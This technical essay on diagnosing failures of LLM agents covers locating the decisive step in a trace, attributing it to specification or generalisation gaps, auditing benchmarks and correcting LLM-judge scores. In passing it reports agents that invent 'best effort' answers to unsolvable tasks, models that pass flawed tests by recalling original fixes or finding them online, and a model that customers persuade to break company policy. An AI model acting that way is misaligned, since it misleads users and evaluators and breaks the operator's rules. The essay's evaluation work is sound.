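When an agent produces a bad result, the developer needs to find the point in the trace where the decisive error occurred (step localisation) and decide which gap produced it (gap attribution). The kind of repair needed depends on the gap, so a developer who knows exactly which step failed can still choose the wrong repair. People often confuse the two tasks because the cause of an error can seem obvious once they have found the faulty step.

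Suppose an agent summarises conversations between doctors and patients, and one summary gives a dose of 200 g when the doctor prescribed 200 mg. A single model call wrote the summary, so the developer knows where the wrong dose entered it, but there are still at least three possible explanations. The transcript may contain the wrong dose, which the model copied. The prompt may not tell the model to check doses. Or the transcript may be correct and the model made a mistake.

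Checking the transcript shows whether the model made the mistake. But if the transcript has the wrong dose, the faulty transcript and the missing instruction can both explain the bad summary, because either correcting the transcript or adding the instruction might have prevented it.

| Dose in the transcript | Does the prompt ask for a dose check? | Likely gap | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
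| 200 mg | Yes or no | Generalisation | Split the task or use a stronger model |
| 200 g | No | Specification, perhaps because the developer had never seen such a transcript | Add the instruction, or correct the transcript |
| 200 g | Yes | Generalisation | Check doses in a separate call or in code |

The summary looks the same in all three rows. In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025), Vinay, a security researcher at Microsoft, argues that teams often blame the model's reasoning when the problem is an ambiguous prompt, conflicting instructions or a broken tool. Developers also make the opposite mistake, investigating a tool when the model called it with invalid arguments. Vinay doesn't measure how common these mistakes are, but they are easy to make when the only evidence is a wrong answer.

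### Finding the decisive step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an error in a failed run as decisive if replacing that action with a correct one would make the run succeed. The earlier steps stay as they were, and the later ones adjust to the correction. When a run has several decisive errors, the researchers choose the earliest.

The definition is harder to apply than it looks, because someone has to decide how the later steps would change. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions change to become correct. If that includes removing unrelated mistakes, a harmless slip at the start of a run would count as decisive instead of the mistake that caused the failure.

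The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several LLM-based agents work together on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other system, Magentic-One, is a team of five agents designed by hand, and its runs have up to 130 steps.

Three experts on AI agents spent 84 hours in total labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and discussed these until everyone agreed. They worked from the logs and didn't rerun the agents with the step they blamed corrected, so each label is an informed judgement about whether that correction would have prevented the failure.

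A later benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), reports how well three annotators agreed before discussing their labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the decisive step. Both values are far better than chance, but a developer who labels traces alone can still expect a colleague to choose a different step fairly often.

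Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a language model, mainly GPT-4o, could find the same agents and steps. They tried three methods: giving the model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. Giving it the whole log worked best for identifying the agent (53.5% correct on average), and going step by step worked best for identifying the step (14.2%).

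Even the 14.2% somewhat overstates how well the methods work, because many of the runs were short. On the algorithm-generated systems, all three methods named the right step less often than random guessing would (19%) when the model didn't have the right answer to the original question. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were not consistently better than GPT-4o, though all of these models are now old.

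Approximate answers were more useful. On the Magentic-One runs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the experts' choice 43% of the time. All three methods also identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often across those runs. A developer could therefore use such a tool to decide which part of a system to examine first, even if it is usually wrong about the exact step in a given trace.

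### Marking every error in a trace

A trace can contain many errors, and a developer may want to know about all of them. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 148 traces with 841 labelled errors. Each label gives an error category and a span, which is one unit of activity in a trace, such as a model call or a tool call. Most of the traces come from a web research agent working on GAIA questions, and the rest come from a coding agent fixing bugs from SWE-bench.

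Four people with experience in software engineering and log debugging labelled the traces. Each trace took about two hours, including four rounds of checks. When reviewers went over 63 traces, they changed the labels on between 5% and 6% of spans. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because only 29% of the spans in the benchmark contain an error, and most of the error-free spans should be easy to agree on. Reviewers who edit existing labels may also disagree less than people who label from scratch.

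The annotators also didn't check facts outside the trace, so if an agent faithfully copied a false statement from a web page, the labels may show no error. For the coding traces, the researchers added limits on output length and other constraints to the prompt to provoke mistakes. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of all labelled errors, but may therefore be less common in ordinary use.

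The best model in the original tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the GAIA traces and 5% on the SWE-bench traces when both the span and the category had to be right. The SWE-bench traces were too long for some models to process.

Two later projects did much better by dividing up the work. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (short for goal, plan and action), Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) use several LLM judges, each checking one thing, such as whether the agent followed its plan or called its tools correctly. On 59 of the GAIA traces, which contained 281 labelled errors, the judges together identified 95% of the errors and located the right span for 86%. The best single judge, given the same description of the agent, identified 55% and located the right span for 49%.

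In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) have a model assess each span of a trace separately, and add a few scores for the agent's overall behaviour. They report a localisation accuracy of 0.823 on the GAIA traces and 0.860 on the SWE-bench traces, compared with 0.292 and 0.070 when the same model, GPT-5.4, judged each whole trace at once. This is good evidence that how the model reads a trace matters a great deal. Part of the difference may be clerical, since a single judge has to find the right span's identifier in a very long text and copy it correctly.

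The figures from Jia and colleagues and from Madvil and colleagues measure different things. Jia and colleagues' 86% is the share of labelled errors that the judges located. Madvil and colleagues' 0.823 and 0.860 are the shares of flagged spans that carried a human error label, so a system could score 1.0 by flagging one obvious error per trace and missing the rest. Judges that flag many spans will find most of the errors but also raise false alarms. In Jia and colleagues' test, the share of flagged errors that matched a label ranged from 35% for the plan-quality judge to 88% for the tool-calling judge. Some of the apparent false alarms were real errors that the annotators had missed.

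The results also depend on who does the grading. In the same project, three people checked by hand whether a judge had caught each labelled error, and they found that the tool-calling judge caught 96.9% of the relevant errors. With an automated grader that used a stricter standard, the figure was 78.6% for the same prompts. Most of the researchers work at Snowflake, a data company, and they also applied the judges to Snowflake's own agent. Madvil and colleagues work at Deepchecks and were testing its framework. Independent replications would help in both cases.

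### What a located error leaves open

Madvil and colleagues also found problems in the TRAIL labels. In one trace, the model repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotators attributed the error to the tool call in two of these steps and to the model call that produced the arguments in later ones, although the cause was the same each time. A developer who took the labels literally might debug the tool first and then the model.

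In another trace, an agent skipped the search it had planned and answered from memory. The annotators recorded this as both deviating from the goal and failing to follow an instruction. A third label was for wastefully repeating a search with empty arguments, but the agent had searched only twice and had sensibly simplified its query the second time. These examples show that a method can score highly against the labels without diagnosing failures correctly, though they don't show how many of the 841 labels are wrong.

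Many of the errors also had little effect. Madvil and colleagues counted 44 traces with labelled errors that annotators still scored at least 3.5 out of 5 for overall quality, including three that scored 5. In one of these traces, the agent had only left out a formatting tag. A developer can therefore locate every error and still not know which ones caused a failure.

The kind of error seems hard to identify even when annotators agree on where it occurred. *BenchTrace* (2026) used two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to annotate failures in six environments. When the two marked roughly the same stretch of a run, their agreement on the failure mode ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

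Better definitions might help, but some errors may belong in more than one category. Jia and colleagues had two people assign every TRAIL error to one or more of their dimensions according to its root cause. The 281 errors in the test set received 570 assignments, an average of about two each. The researchers also deliberately limited the dimensions to what the agent controls. This excludes the quality of the tools, such as whether a search engine returns relevant pages, so a developer who relied on these judges alone could not attribute a failure to a bad tool.

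### A "specification" category that means something else

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a widely used list of failures, has a category whose name suggests the specification gap. MAST comes from Cemri and colleagues' (2025) study of systems in which several LLM-based agents cooperate, and it has 14 failure modes in three categories. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it organises 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Some descriptions, such as the one in *LumiMAS* (2025), call the first category "specification issues", while others call it "system design issues".

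*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that system design accounts for 44.2% of failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3% and task verification for 23.5%. The system design category includes failures quite different from unclear instructions, so 44.2% is not the share caused by unclear instructions.

Its most obviously relevant failure mode, "disobey task specification", accounts for 11.8% of failures. In these cases the agent ignored explicit instructions, which in the three-party model is normally a generalisation failure. In another 1.5% of failures, an agent stepped outside its assigned role.

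The remaining 31 percentage points cover repeated steps, lost conversation history and problems with knowing when to stop. A model may repeat a step because it is stuck in a loop, or because the harness has hidden the earlier result. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that repeated steps and lost history arise only when agents share a process, not when each agent keeps its own context. Changing how the system stores its history may therefore fix them without changing the instructions. Stopping problems are the most likely of the three to come from a specification gap, because *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes them as missing termination conditions, and a developer may never have said when the task was finished.

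MAST counts some specification gaps under its other categories. For example, "Fail to ask for clarification" (6.8% of failures) means that an agent went ahead despite an ambiguity. MAST classes this as misalignment between agents, but the ambiguity was already in the request. The share of failures that come from a specification gap could therefore be higher or lower than 44.2%, and it can't be calculated from the published categories.

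The percentages are also less reliable than their precision suggests. A language model assigned the labels, and *Maat* (2026) notes that the latest revision of the taxonomy gives different frequencies from those its own earlier drafts used. In an earlier version of the study, which *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises, human experts examined five frameworks on 150 tasks. Refining the agents' role definitions and coordination was not enough to solve the problems. This may be because agents often break instructions that are already clear, but the new definitions may also have been poor.

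MAST is still useful for naming what goes wrong in a group of agents. A developer who finds many cases of "disobey task specification" knows the symptom but still has to find out whether the instruction was clear, whether it conflicted with another, and whether the agent had it in its context at the time.

### Changing one thing at a time

A more direct way to attribute a failure is to change only one thing and run the agent again. This applies the idea behind Zhang and colleagues' decisive error to causes instead of steps. The developer has to define the failure narrowly beforehand, for example as "the summary contains a dose that no doctor would prescribe". Otherwise a change might remove one error and introduce another, and the run would still count as a failure.

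The easiest test is to give two or three experts the written instruction and the input, and ask them to do the task without further explanation. If they disagree, or agree on an answer that the developer rejects, the instruction is incomplete. If they all produce what the developer wanted, the instruction was probably clear enough, and the failure comes from the generalisation gap.

Experts can fill gaps in the instruction with their own knowledge. A doctor who sees a dose of "200g" will probably correct it out of habit, even if the instruction doesn't mention doses. The developer can check for this by asking the experts which words in the instruction or the input led them to each decision. If a doctor answers that everybody knows the dose is impossible, the requirement came from the doctor's own knowledge, not from the prompt. The developer must then decide whether it is fair to expect the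 model to know the same thing.

The next test is to add the rule that seems to be missing and rerun the agent on the same inputs. If the error disappears, a specification gap is the natural explanation, but the new rule can also work as a reminder of an existing one. Suppose a developer adds "check every dose" to a prompt that already said "report doses accurately and flag anything implausible". If that fixes the problem, the model already had the instruction and was applying it badly.

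To test for a generalisation gap, the developer keeps the requirements the same and makes the work easier, by shortening the input or splitting the task into separate calls. If the agent now succeeds, it can follow the instruction, but not under the original conditions. If the developer also explains the steps better in the prompts for the smaller calls, the test changes both the difficulty and the specification. Copying the original wording avoids this.

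Finally, the developer can correct the data or a tool's result and let the agent continue from there. In the dose example, this means changing "200g" to "200mg" in the transcript. If the summary then comes out right, the agent was passing on an error it had received. Whether it should have caught the error depends on what the developer wanted. A developer who expects the agent to check doses will still see a specification or generalisation gap, while one who only wants a faithful summary will ask the transcription company to fix the error.

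An error message from a tool also isn't enough to identify the cause of a failure. Long, Zhao and Wang (2026) note in *LogicHunter* that the same type of error can come from a mistake in the calling code or from a bug inside the framework. They tested three popular agent frameworks and found 40 previously unknown bugs, 30 of which the frameworks' developers confirmed.

Continuing a run from the middle takes preparation. *DoVer* (2025) describes a system that debugs groups of agents by intervening in a failed run and observing the result. Its developers had to collect new runs with checkpoints, or saved copies of the run's state, because the messages recorded in the published Who&When and MAST failure logs weren't enough to restore that state. A team that wants to use this test should therefore save checkpoints from the start. It also needs a safe copy of any system that the agent can change,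 or each rerun might issue another refund.

None of these tests detects a comprehension gap, so the developer has to ask the team what it knew. If nobody on the team had seen a transcript with an impossible dose when they wrote the prompt, a comprehension gap probably led to the missing rule. If somebody had seen one and forgot to mention it, the team has a different problem that reading more traces won't solve.

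### Allowing for chance

Because results vary between runs, one successful rerun is weak evidence that a change fixed the error. Suppose the agent gets a particular input wrong 60% of the time. If a change has no effect, the next run will still be correct 40% of the time. Five correct runs in a row would then have only about a 1% chance (0.4^5), so five successes would be good evidence that the change had worked.

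Rarer errors take more runs to detect. If the agent makes the error in 20% of runs, it will still get five runs in a row right by luck about 33% of the time. The developer would need 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

The developer should therefore begin by running the unchanged agent several times on each input. This matters especially because the developer chose these traces for having failed, so some of the failures were bad luck and will tend to go away whatever the developer does next. If each of 40 failures recurs in 70% of runs, running the unchanged agent once more will make about 12 of them disappear.

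A team should also rerun some tasks that the agent used to complete correctly, because a rule that fixes 18 failures may interfere with other rules. If the team wrote the rule while looking at those 18 failures, it may fit them too closely, so fresh traces are a fairer test.

Testing 40 failures with the unchanged agent and with each of three changes, at ten runs each, takes 1,600 runs, which can be expensive. Most teams would do better to test a few examples of their most important failure mode.

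### When more than one repair works

Suppose a team has done all of this for 40 failures of its medical summary agent, keeping each change in place while it tries the next. Adding a missing rule fixes 18 failures. Splitting the task into smaller calls fixes 12 more, and correcting the result of a drug-database lookup fixes another 6. The other 4 are unexplained. The team might report that 45% of its failures came from the specification gap and 30% from the generalisation gap.

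Suppose 5 of the 18 failures fixed by the rule would also have disappeared if the team had split the task instead. Splitting the task first would then have fixed 17 failures, and adding the rule afterwards would have fixed only 13.

| Change | Failures fixed, rule first | Failures fixed, splitting first | Failures that no other change fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the rule | 18 | 13 | 13 |
| Split the task | 12 | 17 | 12 |
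| Correct the tool result | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Unexplained | 4 | 4 | – |

If splitting came first, the report would put the generalisation gap at 42.5% and the specification gap at 32.5%. The leading cause would change even though the agent, the failures and the repairs are the same.

The table is based on the assumption that splitting the task fixes its 12 failures without help from the rule. Some failures may need both changes, for instance if the agent has to know to check doses and also needs a separate call to do it properly. Those failures are then attributed entirely to whichever change is made last. If 3 of the 12 needed both changes, starting with the split would attribute 14 failures to splitting and 16 to the rule.

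Teams probably don't try repairs in random order. A team that follows Shankar's advice to fix the prompt first will blame the specification gap for every failure that a prompt change fixes, even when another repair would also have worked. It may then conclude that its instructions are worse than they are.

One remedy is to average the results over all possible orders of repair, a method known in economics as the Shapley value. This attributes 15.5 failures to the rule, 14.5 to splitting and 6 to the tool. These averages share out credit fairly when a team needs a single number for each repair, but they don't describe what caused any individual failure.

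The team would learn more by trying each change separately on the original agent, and then trying them together. It would find that 13 failures need the rule, 12 need the split, 6 need the corrected tool and 5 can be fixed by either the rule or the split. For those 5, the team can choose on other grounds. The rule takes a minute to write, but makes the prompt longer. Splitting the task adds a model call to every future run, but may also help with inputs the team hasn't seen yet. If the team splits the task anyway to fix the other 12 failures, that will fix these 5 too.

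The 4 unexplained failures should stay in the report as unexplained. Fixing them may take a change that nobody has tried, or the developer may not have decided what the right output is. The evaluator may even have marked acceptable outputs as failures.

A repair can work without showing which gap caused the failure. Participants in the *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* study used a feature designed for the generalisation gap to find other kinds of error. Switching to a stronger model, which is a repair for the generalisation gap, may also hide a specification gap, because the stronger model may guess a requirement that the prompt leaves out. A rerun can show only that a certain change was enough to prevent the failure with this model, this harness and the rest of this prompt. If two different changes were each enough, there is no fact about which one was the real repair.

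A failure that either repair fixes may still come from one particular gap, because the three-party model defines the gaps by whether the instructions were clear, not by what fixes the problem. For the 5 failures of this kind, the team can go back to the experts who applied the original instruction. If they could all tell from its wording what to do, the instruction was clear and the added rule was only a reminder. If they disagreed, there was a specification gap, even though splitting the task happened to produce the right answer. In that case the team should still write the rule down, since the next model may guess differently.

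## How does the framework show what is wrong with an evaluation?

An evaluation has cases for the agent to handle, criteria for a good result, and an evaluator that applies those criteria. Shankar and colleagues defined the three gaps to describe pipelines, but an evaluation can go wrong in the same ways. The cases may not resemble real use because the developer doesn't know enough about it (a comprehension gap). The criteria may not express what the developer values (a specification gap). The evaluator may misapply clear criteria (a generalisation gap).

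Suppose an email assistant scores 95% on a test of naming the sender, but customers keep complaining about wrong names. The test set may contain no forwarded messages. The criterion may accept any name in the email's header, when the developer wanted the person making the request. Or the criterion may be fine, but an LLM judge may pass wrong names anyway. The first problem requires adding forwarded messages, the second rewriting the criterion, and the third replacing the judge. If the developer picks the wrong fix, the score will be as misleading as before.

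### Cases that don't resemble real use

Researchers often build benchmarks for agents from finished work, such as software bugs that somebody has already fixed. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AlphaEval* that this makes the cases too tidy. When companies ask for work, they leave out requirements that everyone in their trade finds obvious, and the necessary information is scattered over several documents. Experts judge the results on several qualities at once, and their standards change. Some participating companies raised theirs during the project because agents had improved.

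The researchers spent about a month with each company, learning how it worked and agreeing on tasks. One company that handles clinical trial data first said it needed to convert Word documents to JSON, a structured data format. In meetings, the researchers learned that the agent would also have to work out the phases of a trial, extract the rules that trigger each step, match them to fields in a form and check the constraints between them. An evaluation based on the company's first description would have tested only file conversion, and an agent could have passed it without being useful to the company.

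AlphaEval contains 94 tasks from seven companies. The researchers estimate that the tasks would take people 2,420 hours. They tested six models in four commercial agent products, in 14 combinations. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in Codex, so a company can't choose an agent by model scores alone.

Some of the failures could only have appeared with realistic cases. When a purchasing task had conflicting constraints and no solution, most agents made up a "best effort" answer instead of reporting the conflict. A benchmark can't reveal this failure if every problem in it has a solution.

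The 64.41 doesn't measure how far ordinary benchmarks are from real work, though. The researchers didn't compare these scores with the same agents' results on an ordinary benchmark with similar scoring, so part of the shortfall may come from how they graded. In one recruitment task, for instance, the agent picks six of 24 applicants and is scored on how well its choice matches the company's actual interview decisions. If the company interviewed six people, random picks would score 25 on average. The best agent's low average of 38.91 on recruitment tasks may partly reflect this way of grading, since another recruiter might also have chosen different people.

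Lu and colleagues also kept the requests vague on purpose, because clarifying them would have removed part of the difficulty. Vague requests are realistic, but they make a low score harder to interpret. The agent may have made a mistake, or it may have chosen a reasonable reading that the company didn't intend.

Developers need cases from their own product to close their comprehension gap, because AlphaEval's cases cover only six fields. Many companies seem to put little effort into collecting them. In AlphaEval's survey of 27 AI companies, 70.4% relied on developers to test as a side task, and 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products.

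### Criteria that miss what matters

In SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug fixes, an agent gets a bug description and the project's code. Its fix must pass tests that it can't see, which come from the original human fix. OpenAI created the set in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many unfair problems remained in the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. At least 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

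In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct repair fails unless it includes a function with that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a repair that fixed three bugs.

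This is a specification gap in the evaluation. The benchmark's creators wanted to know whether an agent could fix the bug, but the tests checked whether its fix matched a particular person's. The tests ran as written, so running them more carefully would not have helped.

The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to the 138 problems, which were not a random sample of the benchmark. It amounts to 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the full 500, and the other 362 may contain more. An agent that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so there may have been little room left for honest improvement.

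GPT-5.2 still solved 31 flawed problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce some of the original repairs. Problems that appeared in a model's training data don't represent new work well, which is a fault in the cases. This fault partly hid the one in the criteria, because a model that can reproduce the original repair can meet requirements it was never given.

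OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while human engineers found 249. Frontier models had reached 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. One likely reason is that some tests check too little and accept incomplete repairs.

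METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) gives a clearer example of tests that check too little. METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed all of the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready for the project to accept.

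All four submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had problems with documentation. In one, the core function was wrong even though it had passed the tests. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to complete the tasks.

Four submissions is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing submissions were good enough to accept, there would be about a 6% chance that all four were bad. But Kirgis and colleagues cite a similar but larger problem on SWE-bench, where a 2026 study found that project maintainers would reject half of the solutions that passed. Newer models may also write better documentation than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

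Whether 38% overstates the agent's success depends on what the developer wants. The two projects have hundreds of contributors and strict rules for documentation and formatting. Someone who needs a script for one afternoon may be happy with any code that works, so the tests leave out much less of what that person wants.

### Judges that misapply clear criteria

When code scores outputs, a wrong score usually means that the criteria were wrong or that the code has a bug. An LLM judge can also misapply good criteria. It can fail good outputs or pass bad ones, and these errors have different effects, so a developer should measure them separately. The two measures are the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and the true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of bad outputs that it fails.

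In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured both rates for two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. The judges graded two smaller models' answers to exam-style mathematics and biology questions, where each answer is either right or wrong. Fiedler combines the rates into Youden's J, which is TPR + TNR − 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often.

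The results ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. The lowest was for Mistral Large grading one model's biology answers. Its uncertainty range included zero, so the judge's verdicts may have contained no information. The same judge scored 0.38 on the other model's biology answers, so a judge can be much better at grading one system than another, even on the same subject.

AlphaEval's judge did better. Two experts, one strict and one lenient, checked 1,000 of its decisions on individual grading points. The judge agreed with the strict expert 85.0% of the time and with the lenient one 89.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 84.7% of the time. By this measure, the judge was about as good as a third expert, though fairly lenient.

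Claude Opus 4.6 was both the judge and the model in the best-scoring agent, and models are known to favour their own writing. But agents with Opus 4.6 also came first in recruitment, purchasing and software, where a program produced the main score, so favouritism can't explain all of Opus's lead.

Agreement with experts alone can make a judge look better than it is. If the experts rate 95% of an agent's outputs as good, a judge that passes every output will agree with them 95% of the time and never catch a failure.

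### Correcting the score

A developer who knows a judge's TPR and TNR can estimate the true pass rate from the one the judge reports. Let *θ* be the true pass rate and *p* the observed one. The judge passes a share TPR of the good outputs and a share 1 − TNR of the bad ones, so:

*p* = *θ* × TPR + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms with *θ* gives:

*p* = *θ* × (TPR + TNR − 1) + (1 − TNR)

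Solving for *θ* gives the correction:

*θ* = (*p* + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 80% of an agent's outputs, with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.50. The true pass rate is (0.80 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.45, or about 67%. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 667 would then be good and 333 bad. The judge would pass about 633 of the good ones and 167 of the bad ones, which adds up to the original 80%.

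Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that an imperfect judge makes poor systems look better than they are and very good ones look worse. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the TNR when the judge passes 80% of outputs and has a TPR of 0.95.

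| Judge's TNR | Estimated true pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 83% |
| 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.30 | 40% |
| 0.10 | −200% (impossible) |

With a TNR of 0.80, the two kinds of error cancel out and the observed rate happens to be right. The figures in the last row are inconsistent. A judge with these error rates would pass at least 90% of any set of outputs, so it could have a pass rate of 80% only by chance in a small sample. Either the developer measured one of the rates wrongly or the judge behaved differently on the new outputs.

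The formula fails when TPR + TNR = 1, because it divides by zero. A judge with these rates passes the same share of good and bad outputs, so its pass rate doesn't depend on how good the agent is. Lee and colleagues require the sum to be greater than 1. When it is only slightly greater, a tiny error in any input can change the result greatly.

In practice, the developer has to estimate the TPR and TNR by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels. If the labelled sample contains only 20 bad outputs and the judge catches ten, the TNR could plausibly be anything from 0.30 to 0.70. Even with a TPR of exactly 0.95, the true pass rate could then be anywhere from 40% to 77%. If the judge instead catches 100 of 200 bad outputs, the range narrows to about 61% to 71%.

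Bad outputs are often scarce, so the developer may want to look for them when choosing what to label. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the labelled sample has a different share of good outputs from the test set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. The error rates would differ if the developer labelled only obvious failures, because the judge would look better at catching failures than it is.

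The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct. AlphaEval's experts disagreed on about 15% of decisions, so with criteria like theirs, the corrected score would depend on whose labels the developer used. The formula also corrects only the total. In the example above, 167 of the 800 outputs that the judge passed are bad, but the formula can't show which ones.

### Comparing two versions of an agent

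Developers often use a judge to check whether a change helped. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1. With the judge above, a real improvement of ten percentage points would appear as 4.5 points.

The problem is worse if the change affects the kinds of mistakes the agent makes. Suppose a new prompt makes the agent's replies more fluent, so its failures are harder to notice. The true pass rate falls from 67% to 64%, and the judge's TNR falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The judge now passes 82% of outputs, up from 80%. If the developer corrects this figure with the old TNR, the estimate is 72%, so the agent appears to have improved by about five points when it has become about three points worse.

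Fiedler found a reversal like this in his biology data. When he used the judge's error rates from one model to correct both models' scores, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. In his simulations, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the raw one when the judge's accuracy differed enough between the two models.

He therefore recommends measuring the judge separately on each system, at least until there is good evidence that its error rates are stable. He also tested the PPI++ method, which starts from the pass rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge's scores only to adjust it. It worked better with weak judges, but it needs labelled outputs from every system in the comparison. A developer who changes the prompt every week could have to label a lot of outputs, and it may be quicker to have a person compare 50 pairs of outputs directly.

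### What the logs add to a score

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can trust an agent's score without examining the logs of its runs. People conclude from a score that it reflects what the agent can do, that the agent will therefore be useful in practice, and that it will be safe to deploy. Each conclusion can be wrong in ways that a list of passes and failures doesn't show. The agent may have looked up the answer, or a faulty tool may have prevented it from succeeding. It may also have completed the task after doing something dangerous.

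The researchers' main example is TAU-bench Airline, the test with simulated airline customers. They examined runs by 13 agents and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading. On average, agents succeeded in all five attempts on 20.8% of the original tasks and 40.0% of those left after the researchers removed the faulty ones.

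These errors are evidence of a specification gap in the benchmark, since many of its official answers didn't follow its own policy. The size of the increase may be overstated, because the researchers started with tasks that almost every agent failed, which made them more likely to find errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them. However, they checked each task by hand, and another team had independently found many of the same problems.

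The logs also showed a behaviour that the overall score did not. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy about four times as often. An airline whose customers argue more than the simulated ones would get very different results from the two models.

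Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks wouldn't remove the need for log analysis, because designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent might find. This seems right, especially for long tasks. They also respond to the objection that only results matter, arguing that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that came from a shortcut may not happen again.

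A more practical objection is that reading so many logs requires LLM judges, which also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues think that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. This fits the evidence that several narrow judges find more errors in a trace than a single general one. But the developer still needs to measure the TPR and TNR of a judge that reads logs against human labels in the same way.

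Some problems with an evaluation can be found without logs. METR read code that had passed the tests and found that it wasn't good enough. OpenAI's engineers could see that a test required a particular function name by comparing the test with the description, which didn't mention the name. Logs are essential for finding out how an agent reached its result. For example, METR had to check the runs to exclude those in which the agent had found the human-written repair online.

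Logs are also more useful when the developer knows what they want to learn from them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends deciding this first, and separates the question of whether an agent can do a task from the question of whether the evaluation worked as intended. A developer can start with the second question by reading the logs of a few passes and a few failures and judging whether each score was fair.

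### When to build an evaluator

Shankar and Husain's course organises this work as a cycle of analysing, measuring and improving. The developer starts with error analysis, then builds evaluators for the failure modes worth tracking and estimates how often each occurs. They then change the prompt, the tools or the model, and start again because the change may have caused new failures.

The course advises developers to fix unclear instructions before building evaluators for them, largely because fixing the instructions takes less effort. Writing an evaluator also requires the decision that is missing from the prompt. For example, a developer cannot write a criterion for "short" summaries without deciding what "short" means. Once they have decided, they can put the definition in the prompt straight away, and the failure may never return.

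The argument against this advice is that a fixed instruction can stop working. Models follow each rule less reliably as a prompt grows, and a new version of a model may apply an old rule differently. Software developers normally handle this with regression tests, which check that fixed bugs stay fixed. Shankar's habit of reading about 30 new traces after a fix is a good check at the time, but it won't catch a failure caused by a model update six months later.

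Much of this disagreement is about cost. The advice makes most sense for LLM judges, which are expensive to build and maintain. A regression test can be much simpler. The developer can save the input that caused the failure, run the agent on it ten times after every change to the prompt or model, and check the results with a few lines of code. If the failure returns in 20% of runs, ten runs have about an 89% chance of showing it at least once.

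A developer should probably write a test in code for a refund limit or a summary's length as soon as they fix the prompt. The test takes minutes to write, and the refund check can also run in the live product. Code can't check something like a friendly tone, so there it is more reasonable to see whether the failure comes back before building an evaluator. But if the failure would do serious harm, the developer may need an expensive evaluator even if the new instruction seems to work.

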